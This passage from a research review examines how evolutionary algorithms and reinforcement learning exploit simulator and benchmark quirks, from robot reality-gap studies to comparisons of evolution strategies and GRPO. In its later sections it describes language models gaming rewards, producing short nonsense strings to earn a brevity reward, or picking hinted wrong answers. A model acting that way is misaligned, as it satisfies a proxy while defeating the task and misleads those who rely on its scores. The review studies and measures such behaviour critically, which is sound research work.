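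Moshaiov and Zadok credit the sorting step, but their experiment doesn't isolate it, because the sorting networks also adjusted themselves to their sensor readings during training and evolved through a special two-stage procedure. The test also used only one new maze, one start and one target, so it can't show how often either type would succeed in other mazes.

Moving a controller from simulation to a physical robot changes many conditions at once. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) compared popular methods of evolving neural networks for robot swarms. The networks performed well in simulation but not on real robots. The ranking of the methods in simulation also disappeared on the real robots, so simulation scores were a poor guide to choosing a method.

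*Towards an integrated automatic design process for robot swarms* mentions an argument that the loss of performance between simulation and real robots is a sort of overfitting to the design conditions. That description covers both exploits of simulator errors and ordinary failures in unfamiliar situations. Researchers can't distinguish the two from a low score on real robots alone, but they can by changing one suspected feature of the simulator at a time.

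### Policies that held up

Some evolved controllers cope with large changes. Tutum and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Adapting to Unseen Environments through Explicit Representation of Context*, evolved networks to play Flappy Ball, where a ball must fly through gaps between pipes. The network can flap upwards or forwards, while gravity pulls the ball down and drag slows it. During evolution, the researchers varied the strength of one of these four effects at a time, by up to 20 per cent. The final test varied all four together by up to 75 per cent, over 30,000 episodes.

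The experiment compared three network designs. A "skill" network reacted to the current situation, a "context" network had a memory of earlier observations, and the third design combined the two. Evolution continued until each network passed an average of at least 22 pipes per episode with no more than 0.01 collisions. Because all three designs met the same standard before the test, their held-out results are easier to compare.

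The combined design passed far more pipes and had far fewer collisions than either of the others. Its memory let it detect how the ball was responding and adjust its flaps. Size does not explain the advantage, because a larger skill network with as many parameters as the combined design did worse in the test than the small one, apparently because it overfitted more easily.

Withholding information from the controller can also make a policy less brittle. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020), Yujin Tang, Duong Nguyen and David Ha used CMA-ES to evolve agents for Take Cover and a car-racing game. An attention module selected a few small patches of the screen, and the controller received only their positions. The agents kept playing well, without further evolution, when the researchers changed the colours in the racing game or the walls and floor in Take Cover.

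The controller never received the colours, so a change in colour could affect it only by changing which patches the attention module selected. The controller's dependence on that selection also explains why the agent stopped driving properly when the researchers replaced the grass beside the track with a video. The attention module selected patches of the video instead of the road.

Two studies from 2025 address related questions, but neither tests a finished neural controller before and after a change in the conditions it evolved under. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) compares evolutionary and reinforcement learning methods on a series of increasingly difficult tasks. The networks keep learning at each stage, so the results measure how well a method builds on earlier skills, not how well a fixed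 policy copes with a change. Most direct tests of fixed neural controllers come from older work, such as the two-pole balancing tests of 2017 and the swarm experiments of 2021.

The other study, *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025), compares neural networks with policies written as programs. In one set of grid-world tasks, simple networks trained with PPO received only a few observations and their own previous action. They learned on a 12-by-12 grid and still worked on a 100-by-100 grid, while more elaborate networks failed to scale. In a car-racing simulator, a driver trained with the original reward crashed on a track it had not trained on. A reward that encouraged more cautious driving made the driver slower but allowed it to complete that track.

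Rajabpour and colleagues also used FunSearch, an LLM-driven evolutionary search, to write programs that find the shortest path through a maze with wide corridors. Neural policies struggled with this task, but FunSearch produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that checks every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on. It finds a shortest path in any such maze if it has enough memory and a correct map. FunSearch doesn't need to test programs on every kind of maze, because breadth-first search doesn't depend on a particular layout.

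LLM-driven search also produced Gallego's sumcheck kernel, which has special code for d = 2. An evolved program can therefore be much more robust than a neural network if the search finds a general algorithm, or fail as soon as one number changes if the search finds a shortcut for the test cases.

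## Evolving under varied conditions: what it fixes and what it costs

A walking gait may not work in new conditions, so experimenters who want a robust gait usually vary the conditions during evolution. If a quirk is present in only some evaluations, a policy that depends on it scores well only in those.

Selection then acts on the policy's average over the conditions. Take the walker that slides 8.6 metres on its chest over slippery ground, and suppose it manages only 0.5 metres on ordinary ground. If a share p of the test grounds are slippery, its average distance in metres is

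0.5 + 8.1p

A clumsy walker that covers 5 metres on any ground beats the slider when p is below about 0.56. The slider averages 1.3 metres when p is 0.1 and 6.2 metres when p is 0.7. Varying a quirk therefore removes an exploit only if some other behaviour has a higher average across the conditions. It doesn't remove a loophole that exists in every condition. Sims's tall creatures, for example, would have gained speed by falling over no matter how much he varied the friction.

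A high average can also hide a failure in one condition. A policy that covers 10 metres in nine conditions and falls immediately in the tenth averages 9 metres, so it beats one that covers 8.5 metres in all ten. Pagliuca and Nolfi (2018), in *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution*, mention scoring each candidate on its worst condition as an alternative, but use the average in their own experiments.

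### Many candidates or many conditions

As with repeat runs, each extra condition uses up an episode that could have tested a new candidate. Suppose an experimenter can afford 1,000 episodes for one round of selection. Skill has a standard deviation of 1 across candidates, and the conditions move each candidate's score up or down with a standard deviation of 3. By the earlier formula for selected skill, if each of n candidates faces r conditions, the winner's expected skill is

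κₙ / √(1 + 9/r)

| Conditions per candidate | Candidates | Winner's expected skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 50 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.5 |

When each candidate is tested under only one condition, the winner is usually one that happened to get a condition that suited it. With a hundred conditions per candidate, the scores are accurate, but the best of ten candidates is not very good. Results are much the same anywhere between 10 and 50 conditions per candidate.

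The model assumes that every candidate draws its own conditions. If all candidates face the same conditions, any difficulty they share cancels out of the ranking, as it did for the paired launches in Slime Volley. Suppose shared difficulty accounts for 8 of the 9 units of variance that the conditions cause. Testing all 1,000 candidates under a single common condition then raises the winner's expected skill from 1.0 to 2.3.

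The model also leaves out everything that happens over many generations. A lineage can meet hundreds of conditions even if each candidate meets only a few, and longer evaluations leave time for fewer generations. The model assumes a normal distribution, but Pagliuca and Nolfi point out that the effects of changed conditions are usually lopsided and depend strongly on the candidate.

They measured the trade-off over whole runs, using a cart that had to balance two poles from random starting states. Every run had a budget of 32 million episodes. All candidates in a generation faced the same conditions, which changed every generation. The table gives the average share of an episode, over 500 validation episodes, for which the final controllers kept the poles up. The evolution strategy xNES is a close relative of CMA-ES.

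| Conditions per candidate | xNES | CMA-ES | NEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.06 |

Each run's winner was selected and scored on the same 500 episodes, so the scores are probably slightly too high. This bias cannot explain the jump between one condition and ten. As in the model, the best range for the number of conditions is broad. Pagliuca and Nolfi conclude that about 50 conditions are enough for every algorithm they tried.

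In another of their experiments, networks learned to drive a simulated racing car from random starting points on a track. The best evolved driver scored 5,078, against 4,659 for the best human-written driver supplied with the game. But every episode used the same track, so selection never penalised a driver for depending on that track's bends.

### How often to change the conditions

An experimenter may test each candidate under several conditions but use the same set in every generation. A policy that happens to suit that set then passes the advantage to its descendants, as with any other quirk. In their experiments with two poles on sloping ground, Milano and colleagues compared a fixed set with sets that changed every generation or every 100 generations. The table gives the best average score for each schedule, measured as the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the poles stayed balanced.

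| Conditions change | Conditions per candidate | Score under new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 200 | 659 |
| Every 100 generations | 25 | 760 |
| Every generation | 25 | 710 |

All three schedules had the same budget of 50 million episodes. A larger permanent set partly made up for never changing the conditions, but beyond 200 conditions the scores fell again. Changing the conditions between generations did not make up for testing each candidate on too few. With one condition per candidate, the best score was 130, even though each lineage faced a new condition every generation.

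One drawback of frequent change is that the algorithm has to retest surviving parents so that none of them keeps a lucky score. But a change every 100 generations also worked best when every run lasted 5,000 generations, so the extra testing does not explain that result. Milano and colleagues suggest that conditions must stay stable long enough for useful mutations to become established. In their runs, controllers that changed more over the generations also tended to perform better, but this correlation does not show which caused which.

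The best schedule for changing the conditions depends on the algorithm. In Pagliuca and Nolfi's experiments with 20 conditions per candidate, CMA-ES scored 0.36 with a permanent set, 0.46 with a change every generation and 0.57 with a change every 25 generations. xNES did best with a change every generation, though it scored 0.52 with a permanent set. The score of a simple algorithm that only mutated its parents rose from 0.04 with a permanent set to 0.34 with a change every ten generations. NEAT showed no significant benefit from any schedule.

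### Noise in the simulator

Simulators differ from real robots in too many ways to list, and many researchers add random noise to mask the differences. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much noise to add. The reality gap is the loss of performance when a policy evolved in simulation runs on a physical robot.

They simulated the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across, using measurements of its motors and sensors. A genetic algorithm evolved neural networks to avoid obstacles or to drive towards a lamp. They ran it five times for each task at each of three noise levels: none, the amount they had measured on the real robot, and double that amount. They scored the winners by eye, out of ten, on how well they behaved in simulation and how closely the real robot matched that behaviour.

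| Task | Noise | Behaviour in simulation | Match with the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Doubled | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Seeking light | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Seeking light | Doubled | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise gave the best match on both tasks, although subjective marks for five runs are weak evidence about small differences. In simulation without noise, one obstacle avoider turned exactly ninety degrees every time and circled the arena indefinitely. The real robot's turns were never exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off this route and hit things because its network ignored the sensors on one side.

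This kind of noise removes exploits that work only when conditions repeat exactly. It does not remove exploits that rely on errors much larger than the noise, such as a collision bug that throws a robot across the arena.

### Policies that depend on the noise

Doubled noise produced the worst match between the simulator and the real robot, in a network that steered towards the lamp. The network used one light sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received so little light that their signals were too weak to have an effect. In the simulator, the extra noise occasionally raised both signals together and drove the robot forwards. The real robot mostly jittered from side to side, and sometimes backed away into the rear wall.

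Some invented numbers show how doubling the noise can have such a large effect. Suppose each signal is 2 units too weak, and the noise in the two sensors is independent, with a standard deviation of 1. Noise then makes each signal strong enough in 2.3 per cent of time steps, and both at once in about one step in 1,900. With a standard deviation of 2, these figures rise to 16 per cent and about one step in 40. At ten steps a second, the robot would get a push forwards about every four seconds instead of every three minutes. Trials lasted only twenty seconds, so with the lower noise most would include no push at all.

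The pattern of a simulator's noise can also be a quirk. *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality* (Meeden, 1998) found that some real sensors make correlated errors, whereas simulators usually gave each sensor independent noise. A policy can reduce independent errors by averaging several sensors, but this works poorly if the sensors are all wrong in the same direction. Policies transferred better to reality when Meeden's simulator included correlated errors.

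Extra noise doesn't always slow evolution down. Anil Seth evolved a simulated Khepera robot to navigate home, and found that high noise levels led to more complex behaviour and could speed up the search. But a policy that copes with noise in simulation may still depend on it, and only a test with less noise can rule that out.

### Minimal simulations

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, explains that the light-seeking network could evolve because the doubled noise was present in every trial, which made it as dependable as any other feature of the simulator. Jakobi therefore recommends varying features between trials, including the noise level, as well as adding realistic noise within each trial.

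The method starts with the few interactions a robot needs for its task, such as how its wheels respond to motor signals. The experimenter models these roughly and varies them slightly from trial to trial, so that policies have to tolerate errors in the model. The simulation includes other features only because the sensors have to return some value, and the experimenter varies these so widely that a policy does best by ignoring them. Since these other features need not be realistic, the program can be short and fast, and Jakobi calls it a minimal simulation.

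In the first experiment, a Khepera drove along a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulation had no junction, so at the end of the first corridor it moved the robot into the middle of a second one, facing the wall. The real maze has an opening behind the robot there, but the simulation had a solid wall. Jakobi made the sensors facing the wall behind the robot return high values in some trials, low values in others and random values in the rest. He also varied the corridor's width between 13 and 23 centimetres.

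Each candidate's score was its average over ten trials. Evolution took about four hours in simulation, while the same number of trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi then ran one evolved network on a real robot, and the robot turned the right way in all 60 trials. Twenty of these were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

The second experiment used a robot with a camera, suspended from a gantry, that had to approach a white triangle and not a white square. Controllers that earlier researchers had evolved on the robot itself succeeded about 80 per cent of the time under certain kinds of lighting, and failed completely when lamps flickered overhead. Jakobi's simulation used a brightness scale from 0 to 15, on which pixels showing a white shape read 14 or 15 and pixels showing the wall read at most 13. The way the readings varied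 within these ranges changed from trial to trial, and pixels showing the floor or ceiling could read anything. The controller evolved in this simulation reached the triangle in 195 of 200 real trials under the flickering lamps.

Evolving on a real robot in a constant environment can therefore produce a more brittle policy than evolving in a crude simulation that varies. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Jakobi used a different kind of network after the earlier kind had repeatedly failed in the varied simulation. The method's main drawback is that with too much variation, no candidate does reliably well, so selection has no good candidates to favor.

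Minimal simulations remove only the quirks that the experimenter has recognised as arbitrary, and Jakobi considers recognising them the hardest part. Unnoticed regularities, such as the alternation of food and poison in the work of Ellefsen and colleagues, stay the same in every trial, and so do loopholes in the scoring formula.

### Testing a few policies on the real robot

In *The Transferability Approach* (2013), Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux account for the simulator's faults without trying to list them. They select policies on two numbers: the policy's score in simulation, and the predicted difference between its behaviour in simulation and on the real robot. During the search, they run a few policies on the robot and measure this difference directly. A statistical model then predicts it for all the other policies from their behaviour in simulation.

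The algorithm keeps a policy unless another is at least as good on both numbers and better on one. Suppose walker A covers 12 metres in simulation with a predicted difference of 9 metres, walker B covers 8 with a difference of 1, and walker C covers 7 with a difference of 3. The algorithm discards C because B is better on both numbers, but it keeps A and B, and the experimenter can choose B at the end. Koos and colleagues tried the method on a small wheeled robot and a four-legged walker. In both cases, about ten experiments on the physical robot were enough to find effective controllers that transferred well.

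The second number penalises exploits of simulator errors even if nobody has identified the error. A soft robot that vibrates its way across simulated ground will behave differently on a real floor. But a tall robot that gains distance by toppling does so both in simulation and in reality, so this method would keep it. It would also keep a policy that depends on something peculiar to the laboratory, as Bird and Layzell's radio depended on nearby computers. And because selection acts on a prediction, it will tend to favour policies for which the prediction is too optimistic. Further trials on the robot can correct this, but they take time and cause wear.

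Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, also use a second source of scores to guide a search. PPO trains a policy in a few simulated environments, and CMA-ES adjusts PPO's reward formula to raise the policy's average score in a second set of environments, where PPO never trains. The resulting policies did better than ordinary PPO in a third set, which neither search had used. They did about as well as policies trained directly on the first two sets together with domain randomisation, which means training under randomly varied conditions.

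This approach can help when the owner of an environment will share scores but not detailed records. It discourages reliance on quirks found only in the training environments, but a quirk also present in the second set still raises the score that CMA-ES optimises.

### Evolving the environments too

Random variation wastes episodes on conditions that are too easy or too hard to separate good policies from bad. POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, avoids this by evolving the environments along with the policies. Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced it in 2019 with a two-legged walker on obstacle courses. An evolution strategy improves a separate walker for each course. POET periodically makes altered copies of the courses and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tests walkers on one another's courses and replaces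 a course's walker if another does better there. POET solved courses that the same evolution strategy could not solve when it trained a walker on them from scratch.

These transfers spread skills that work on more than one course, but POET still scores each walker on its own course, so a trick that works only there can survive. All the courses also share one physics simulator and one scoring formula, so POET does not select against exploits of either.

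Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, criticise methods that train a separate policy for each environment, because the set as a whole becomes less robust and forgets earlier environments. In their system, a language model, GPT-5.2, writes both the environments and the policies as Python programs. In each round it writes several policies for the newest environment, and COvolve keeps the best. COvolve then runs every policy in every environment and works out how often to use each one, choosing the probabilities that make the worst average result as good as possible:

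maximise over p: minⱼ Σᵢ pᵢ mᵢⱼ

where pᵢ is the probability of using policy i, and mᵢⱼ is its success rate in environment j. Finally, the language model writes several new environments, and COvolve keeps the one where this mixture does worst.

For example, suppose policy A succeeds 90 per cent of the time in an old environment and 10 per cent in a new one, while policy B succeeds 30 per cent of the time in the old environment and 70 per cent in the new one. A's worst success rate is 10 per cent and B's is 30 per cent. Using A in a third of episodes and B in the rest gives a success rate of 50 per cent in both environments.

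Sygkounas and colleagues ran COvolve on mazes with keys and locked doors, on a two-dimensional navigation task and in a driving simulator. They tested the maze and driving policies in standard environments that the search had not used. The table compares the mixture with the latest policy alone and with a mixture that uses every policy equally often. The scores are averages over two runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

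| Unseen environment | Latest policy | Equal mixture | COvolve's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a key and a door | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Driving in a new town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The policies worked outside the environments used to evolve them. But in the test mazes, which were simpler than the ones COvolve had generated, its mixture did no better than the latest policy. The test mazes are also public benchmarks, so GPT-5.2 may have learned about them in training. The driving result is a harder test, but with two runs the difference between 0.71 and 0.62 could be chance. All three columns use policies from the same searches, so the table does not show how much evolving the environments helped compared with varying them at random.

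A program that looks only for difficult environments can meet its goal by producing impossible ones, since every policy fails in them. Sygkounas and colleagues guard against this by making the language model build environments from hand-written functions that are meant to guarantee a solution. In the mazes, hand-written checks test whether the agent can reach the goal. If a check wrongly passes an unsolvable maze, COvolve will tend to select that maze.

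## Are evolutionary algorithms more prone to this than reinforcement learning?

Evolutionary algorithms have exploited quirks in walking simulators, Atari games and test suites, but reinforcement learning may have exploited them just as often. To test whether evolutionary algorithms are more prone to this, we would need to check whether evolved policies rely more on benchmark quirks than reinforcement learning policies with the same benchmark score and search effort.

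A fair comparison of evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning has to give both the same search effort, because a longer search has more chances to find a rare exploit. The two methods also have to reach equal scores, since a weak search can miss exploits because it finds nothing that works.

Equal scores also make the measurement easier. Once averaging has removed the noise, a policy's score is its skill plus its quirk value. Suppose two walkers both cover 11 metres, but without a simulator bug the evolved walker covers 6 and the reinforcement learner's walker covers 9. The bug added 5 metres to the evolved walker's score and 2 to the other's, so the evolved walker must have less skill. An experimenter would have to repeat this over many runs of each method, because either method can find or miss an exploit by chance in a single run.

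It's hard to match methods on both score and effort at once. One method may need a hundred times as many trials as another to reach 11 metres, and researchers count effort in different units, such as episodes, time steps or hours of computing. It's probably best to compare the methods twice, once at the same score and once after the same number of time steps.

### Stories without a rate

The best-known evidence that evolutionary algorithms exploit benchmarks is anecdotal. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues received 90 submissions and chose 32 stories because they were surprising. These stories prove that evolution can exploit a benchmark, but they don't show how often it does, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened.

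The number of stories about a method exploiting benchmarks depends on how many people use the method, how often it exploits benchmarks, and how often people notice and report the exploits. Suppose researchers run one method 10,000 times with an exploit rate of 1 per cent, and another 1,000 times with a rate of 5 per cent. If they report every exploit, there will be 100 stories about the first method and only 50 about the second, although the second is five times as prone to exploits.

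Choosing stories because they are surprising also favours spectacular exploits. A robot that flies is more likely to be included than a walker that gains 5 per cent from a rounding error, even if small gains like this are far more common.

The 2026 sequel by Dharna and colleagues, *AI Finds A Way*, has 26 stories from across machine learning, including the reinforcement learning agent that circled in CoastRunners. The stories show that exploits also occur outside evolution, but the sequel doesn't count runs without exploits either, so we can't use it to calculate how often each method produces them.

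### Three ways to train a humanoid

In the paper that demonstrated the hole at the top of a hill, Lehman and colleagues also compared three methods for training a simulated humanoid to walk: the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues, the genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues, and TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. All three trained the same kind of network, with about 167,000 weights, to a score of about 6,000.

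The researchers took ten networks from each method and made 1,000 copies of each, with random noise added to the weights. They ran every copy 100 times, then divided the median copy's score by the original network's score. A result of 0.5 means the typical altered copy scored half as much as the original.

| Method | Search effort before the test | Standard deviation of weight noise during training |
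|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | 1,000,000 episodes | 0.02 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62,505,000 episodes | 0.00224 |
| TRPO | 21,504,000 time steps | None |

With noise of 0.02, the evolution strategy's networks kept significantly more of their score than the others. TRPO's networks came second, and they kept significantly more than the genetic algorithm's networks even when the latter faced noise of only 0.00224, the size of the mutations used to evolve them.

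Reinforcement learning therefore came between the two evolutionary algorithms, and averaging those two would hide the difference between them. The order fits what each method rewards. The evolution strategy maximises the average score of many randomly perturbed copies of a network, so its networks had trained for this test. The genetic algorithm selects networks by their individual scores, and it could not use larger mutations because too few children then matched or beat their parent's performance.

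The algorithms used very different amounts of simulation to reach matched scores. The genetic algorithm used more than 60 times as many episodes as the evolution strategy. TRPO used much less simulation than either, with time steps equivalent to about 21,500 episodes of 1,000 steps.

The experiment also measured only how well networks tolerate changes to their own weights. It did not test the humanoids on new ground or in a simulator with a quirk removed. Lehman and colleagues suggest that networks that tolerate changed weights might also tolerate noise in their environment, but they call this speculation. Chrabaszcz and colleagues' Atari agents give a reason to doubt it, because their scores varied greatly with the starting conditions.

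### Policy gradients in a quality-diversity algorithm

Flageat and colleagues compared the two methods within a single algorithm by varying how much PGA-MAP-Elites used each one. In their 2022 re-runs, this algorithm had made half its new policies with policy gradients. The simulated robots started each episode with their joints in random positions, so a lucky start could give a policy a high score.

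The researchers ran every policy in each archive 50 more times and compared the archive's best recorded score with the best average score from the new runs. PGA-MAP-Elites lost less than 20 per cent on all four tasks, including less than 10 per cent on the two-legged walker and less than 5 per cent on the "half-cheetah" and the four-legged ant. Plain MAP-Elites lost significantly more on every task. When the researchers varied the share of genetic variation, scores dropped most in the version that used only genetic variation.

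They credit a feature of TD3, the reinforcement learning method behind the policy gradients. TD3 trains a second network to predict how much reward will follow an action, and adds noise to the policy's actions when calculating the training targets. This lowers the value of actions that work only when they are exact, and genetic variation has no step that does the same.

Methods that don't use policy gradients can also produce repeatable policies. A version of MAP-Elites that used an evolution strategy did best on another measure, losing the smallest share of its archive's total score, although it also ran each new policy 30 times before deciding whether to keep it.

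PGA-MAP-Elites may have smaller percentage losses partly because its original scores were higher than those of plain MAP-Elites, and each loss is measured as a share of the original score. A drop of 100 points is 10 per cent of 1,000 but 5 per cent of 2,000.

The extra runs also measured luck and not exploits, since a collision bug would have raised the score in all 50 of them.

### Rewarding a language model for short answers

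In the experiment closest to the claim, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion parameters, by rewarding it for answering questions briefly. The reward did not depend on whether an answer was correct or even contained words, so the model could score highly with a short string of nonsense.

They compared their evolution strategy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Researchers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that GRPO maximises

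reward − β · KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities for its outputs have changed, and β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short answers made of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy had no penalty and did not do this. The table shows the average results after 1,000 iterations.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
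|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | None |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | None |

The evolution strategy's rewards were about as high as GRPO's, so weaker optimisation alone does not explain how it avoided nonsense. This result is the best evidence that an evolutionary algorithm can be less prone to exploits than reinforcement learning.

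This evidence is still thin because it comes from one task and one model, with four runs per setting. A method that exploited the reward in half of all runs would show no exploits in four runs one time in 16. An experimenter would need about 60 runs of each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between exploit rates of 30 and 10 per cent. The averages in the table also leave out the runs that produced nonsense, so the first two rows describe only GRPO's better runs.

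The difference also disappeared once β reached 0.0167. Compared with GRPO with a suitable penalty, the evolution strategy's advantage was that it didn't require tuning β. This is useful because Qiu and colleagues expect the best β to vary between problems, but it is a smaller advantage than general resistance to exploits.

Qiu and colleagues nevertheless list "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking" among their findings in the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference. In the paper's impact statement, they call evolution strategies "inherently less susceptible" than gradient-based methods. They cite the humanoid experiment in support, but that experiment tested the effect of noise in the weights and did not test for exploits.

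### Does an exploit have to survive random changes?

Qiu and colleagues explain their result by what each method averages over. An evolution strategy averages scores across many altered versions of a model. They argue that versions close to one that exploits the reward usually score poorly, which lowers the average. GRPO instead chooses each word randomly, which gives it many chances to find a symbol that earns reward through an exploit.

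The first part of this argument holds only if the exploit is fragile enough. Suppose an exploit takes a walker 11 metres, but random changes to the parameters break it in a share b of the variants, which then cover only 2 metres. The average over the cloud is

11 − 9b

The evolution strategy prefers an ordinary gait whose variants average 8.5 metres when b is above about 0.28.

An evolution strategy also reacts less to a single discovery. Suppose one of 30 variants finds an exploit and the other 29 have equal scores. After rescaling, the exploiter's score is √29, or about 5.4, however many points the exploit adds. With α at half of σ, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the centre moves about 9 per cent of the way towards the exploiter. If the exploit works only near that variant, the next set of variants may miss it. If it also raises scores closer to the centre, later steps can continue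 in the same direction.

The objection is that an exploit need not be fragile. Being unwanted does not make a behavior more sensitive to changes in the weights, and an exploit can be cruder than a skill that needs precise timing. In Milano and Nolfi's experiments, for example, the evolution strategy produced walkers that stood still for a bonus, and a robot that is standing firmly will probably still stand after a small change to its weights.

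Policy gradient methods also average over noise, but in the actions rather than the weights. They therefore penalise a behaviour that random actions would ruin, such as a long sequence of perfectly timed moves, while an evolution strategy penalises one that random changes to the weights would ruin. Which method avoids a given exploit depends on which kind of noise disrupts it. A genetic algorithm that runs each policy once, without action noise, doesn't penalise either kind of fragility.

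It is hard to draw a general lesson from the nonsense answers, because random choices seem to have helped GRPO find the exploit, while random actions may have helped PPO avoid one in Milano and Nolfi's walking tasks.

Qiu and colleagues also hypothesize that noise in a model's parameters smooths a jagged reward more effectively than noise in its choice of words, though they acknowledge that this still lacks direct evidence. One could test it by adding noise to the parameters of a model that produces nonsense and seeing how quickly the nonsense disappears.

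### Drift in abilities that the reward ignores

Two papers from 2026 re-examined evolution strategies for language models. Neither tested for exploits, but both are relevant to the claim that these methods change a model's behaviour less than reinforcement learning does.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the evolution strategy from Qiu and colleagues with GRPO on two smaller models and four mathematics and reasoning tasks. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight combinations of model and task, usually by less than five points. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle where Qiu and colleagues had found evolution clearly better, GRPO led by 56.4 to 53.0 per cent with one model and by 37.6 to 15.2 per cent with the other. The papers used different implementations of GRPO, which may explain the disagreement. If the implementation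 can change which method is more accurate, it could also change how often GRPO produces nonsense.

Abdi and colleagues also tested one of the models on HellaSwag, an older benchmark that did not affect the reward, while training it on Countdown. With the evolution strategy, HellaSwag accuracy fell by about 10 per cent from its peak and kept falling after progress on Countdown had almost stopped. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

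Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found a similar pattern when they trained a model on four tasks in turn. After the first task, as in the short-answer experiment, the evolution strategy had changed the model's answers on that task slightly less than GRPO had (a divergence of 0.21, compared with 0.38). But training on mathematics then changed the model's chemistry answers by 0.62 under the evolution strategy and by only 0.01 under GRPO. By the end, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with the evolution strategy and risen to 78.3 with GRPO. But the score on a test of following instructions rose by 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

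The explanation is a random walk. Most directions in a model with billions of parameters have little effect on the reward, and in those directions each update of the evolution strategy is essentially noise. After T updates, the noise has moved the parameters by a distance of about

α · √(dT/N)

where d is the number of parameters and N the number of variants per update. In these experiments α was 0.00075, d about four billion and N 30, so 100 updates should move the model by about 87 units. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.28, so nearly all the movement was noise. GRPO moved the model by 1.00 and reached about the same accuracy.

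These distances also show why random noise may fail to remove an exploit. With σ at 0.0015, each variant lies about 95 units from the centre, whereas GRPO's entire movement was 1.00. But the noise is spread over four billion directions, so it typically moves the model by only 0.0015 along any one of them. If an exploit needed a change as large as GRPO's in one direction, noise that small would hardly disturb it. The noise could still break an exploit that was sensitive to changes in a great many other directions.

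A model trained with an evolution strategy can also become less reliable without exploiting benchmark quirks. Selection depends only on the rewarded task, so abilities the reward doesn't measure can drift. The model can therefore do worse on other tasks even if it is robust to random changes to its weights.

### Overfitting in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also overfits when its training environments never change. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. They trained each agent on a fixed set of between 100 and 16,000 levels, then tested it on new ones. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels overfitted substantially, and some overfitting remained even with 16,000.

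Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues reported in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that agents with perfect training scores could perform very differently in new conditions. Common ways of adding randomness did not reliably prevent or reveal this overfitting. So a perfect score on a fixed benchmark is no better a guide to robustness in reinforcement learning than in evolutionary algorithms.

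Neither study included an evolutionary algorithm, so they can't show which method overfits more. They also concern overfitting to fair examples of a task rather than exploits. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that language model agents game rewards because capable models are optimising a proxy, not because of particular training choices. If so, replacing reinforcement learning with another optimiser would not remove the problem.

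### Evolved prompts against reinforcement learning

In LLM-driven evolution, the model that writes new candidates can recognise an exploit and decline to suggest it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with GEPA, the evolutionary prompt optimiser that Hu and Tang had also tested, using each to improve Qwen3-30B-A3B in three environments whose rewards were easy to exploit. In one environment, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned the reward on those questions only by giving that answer.

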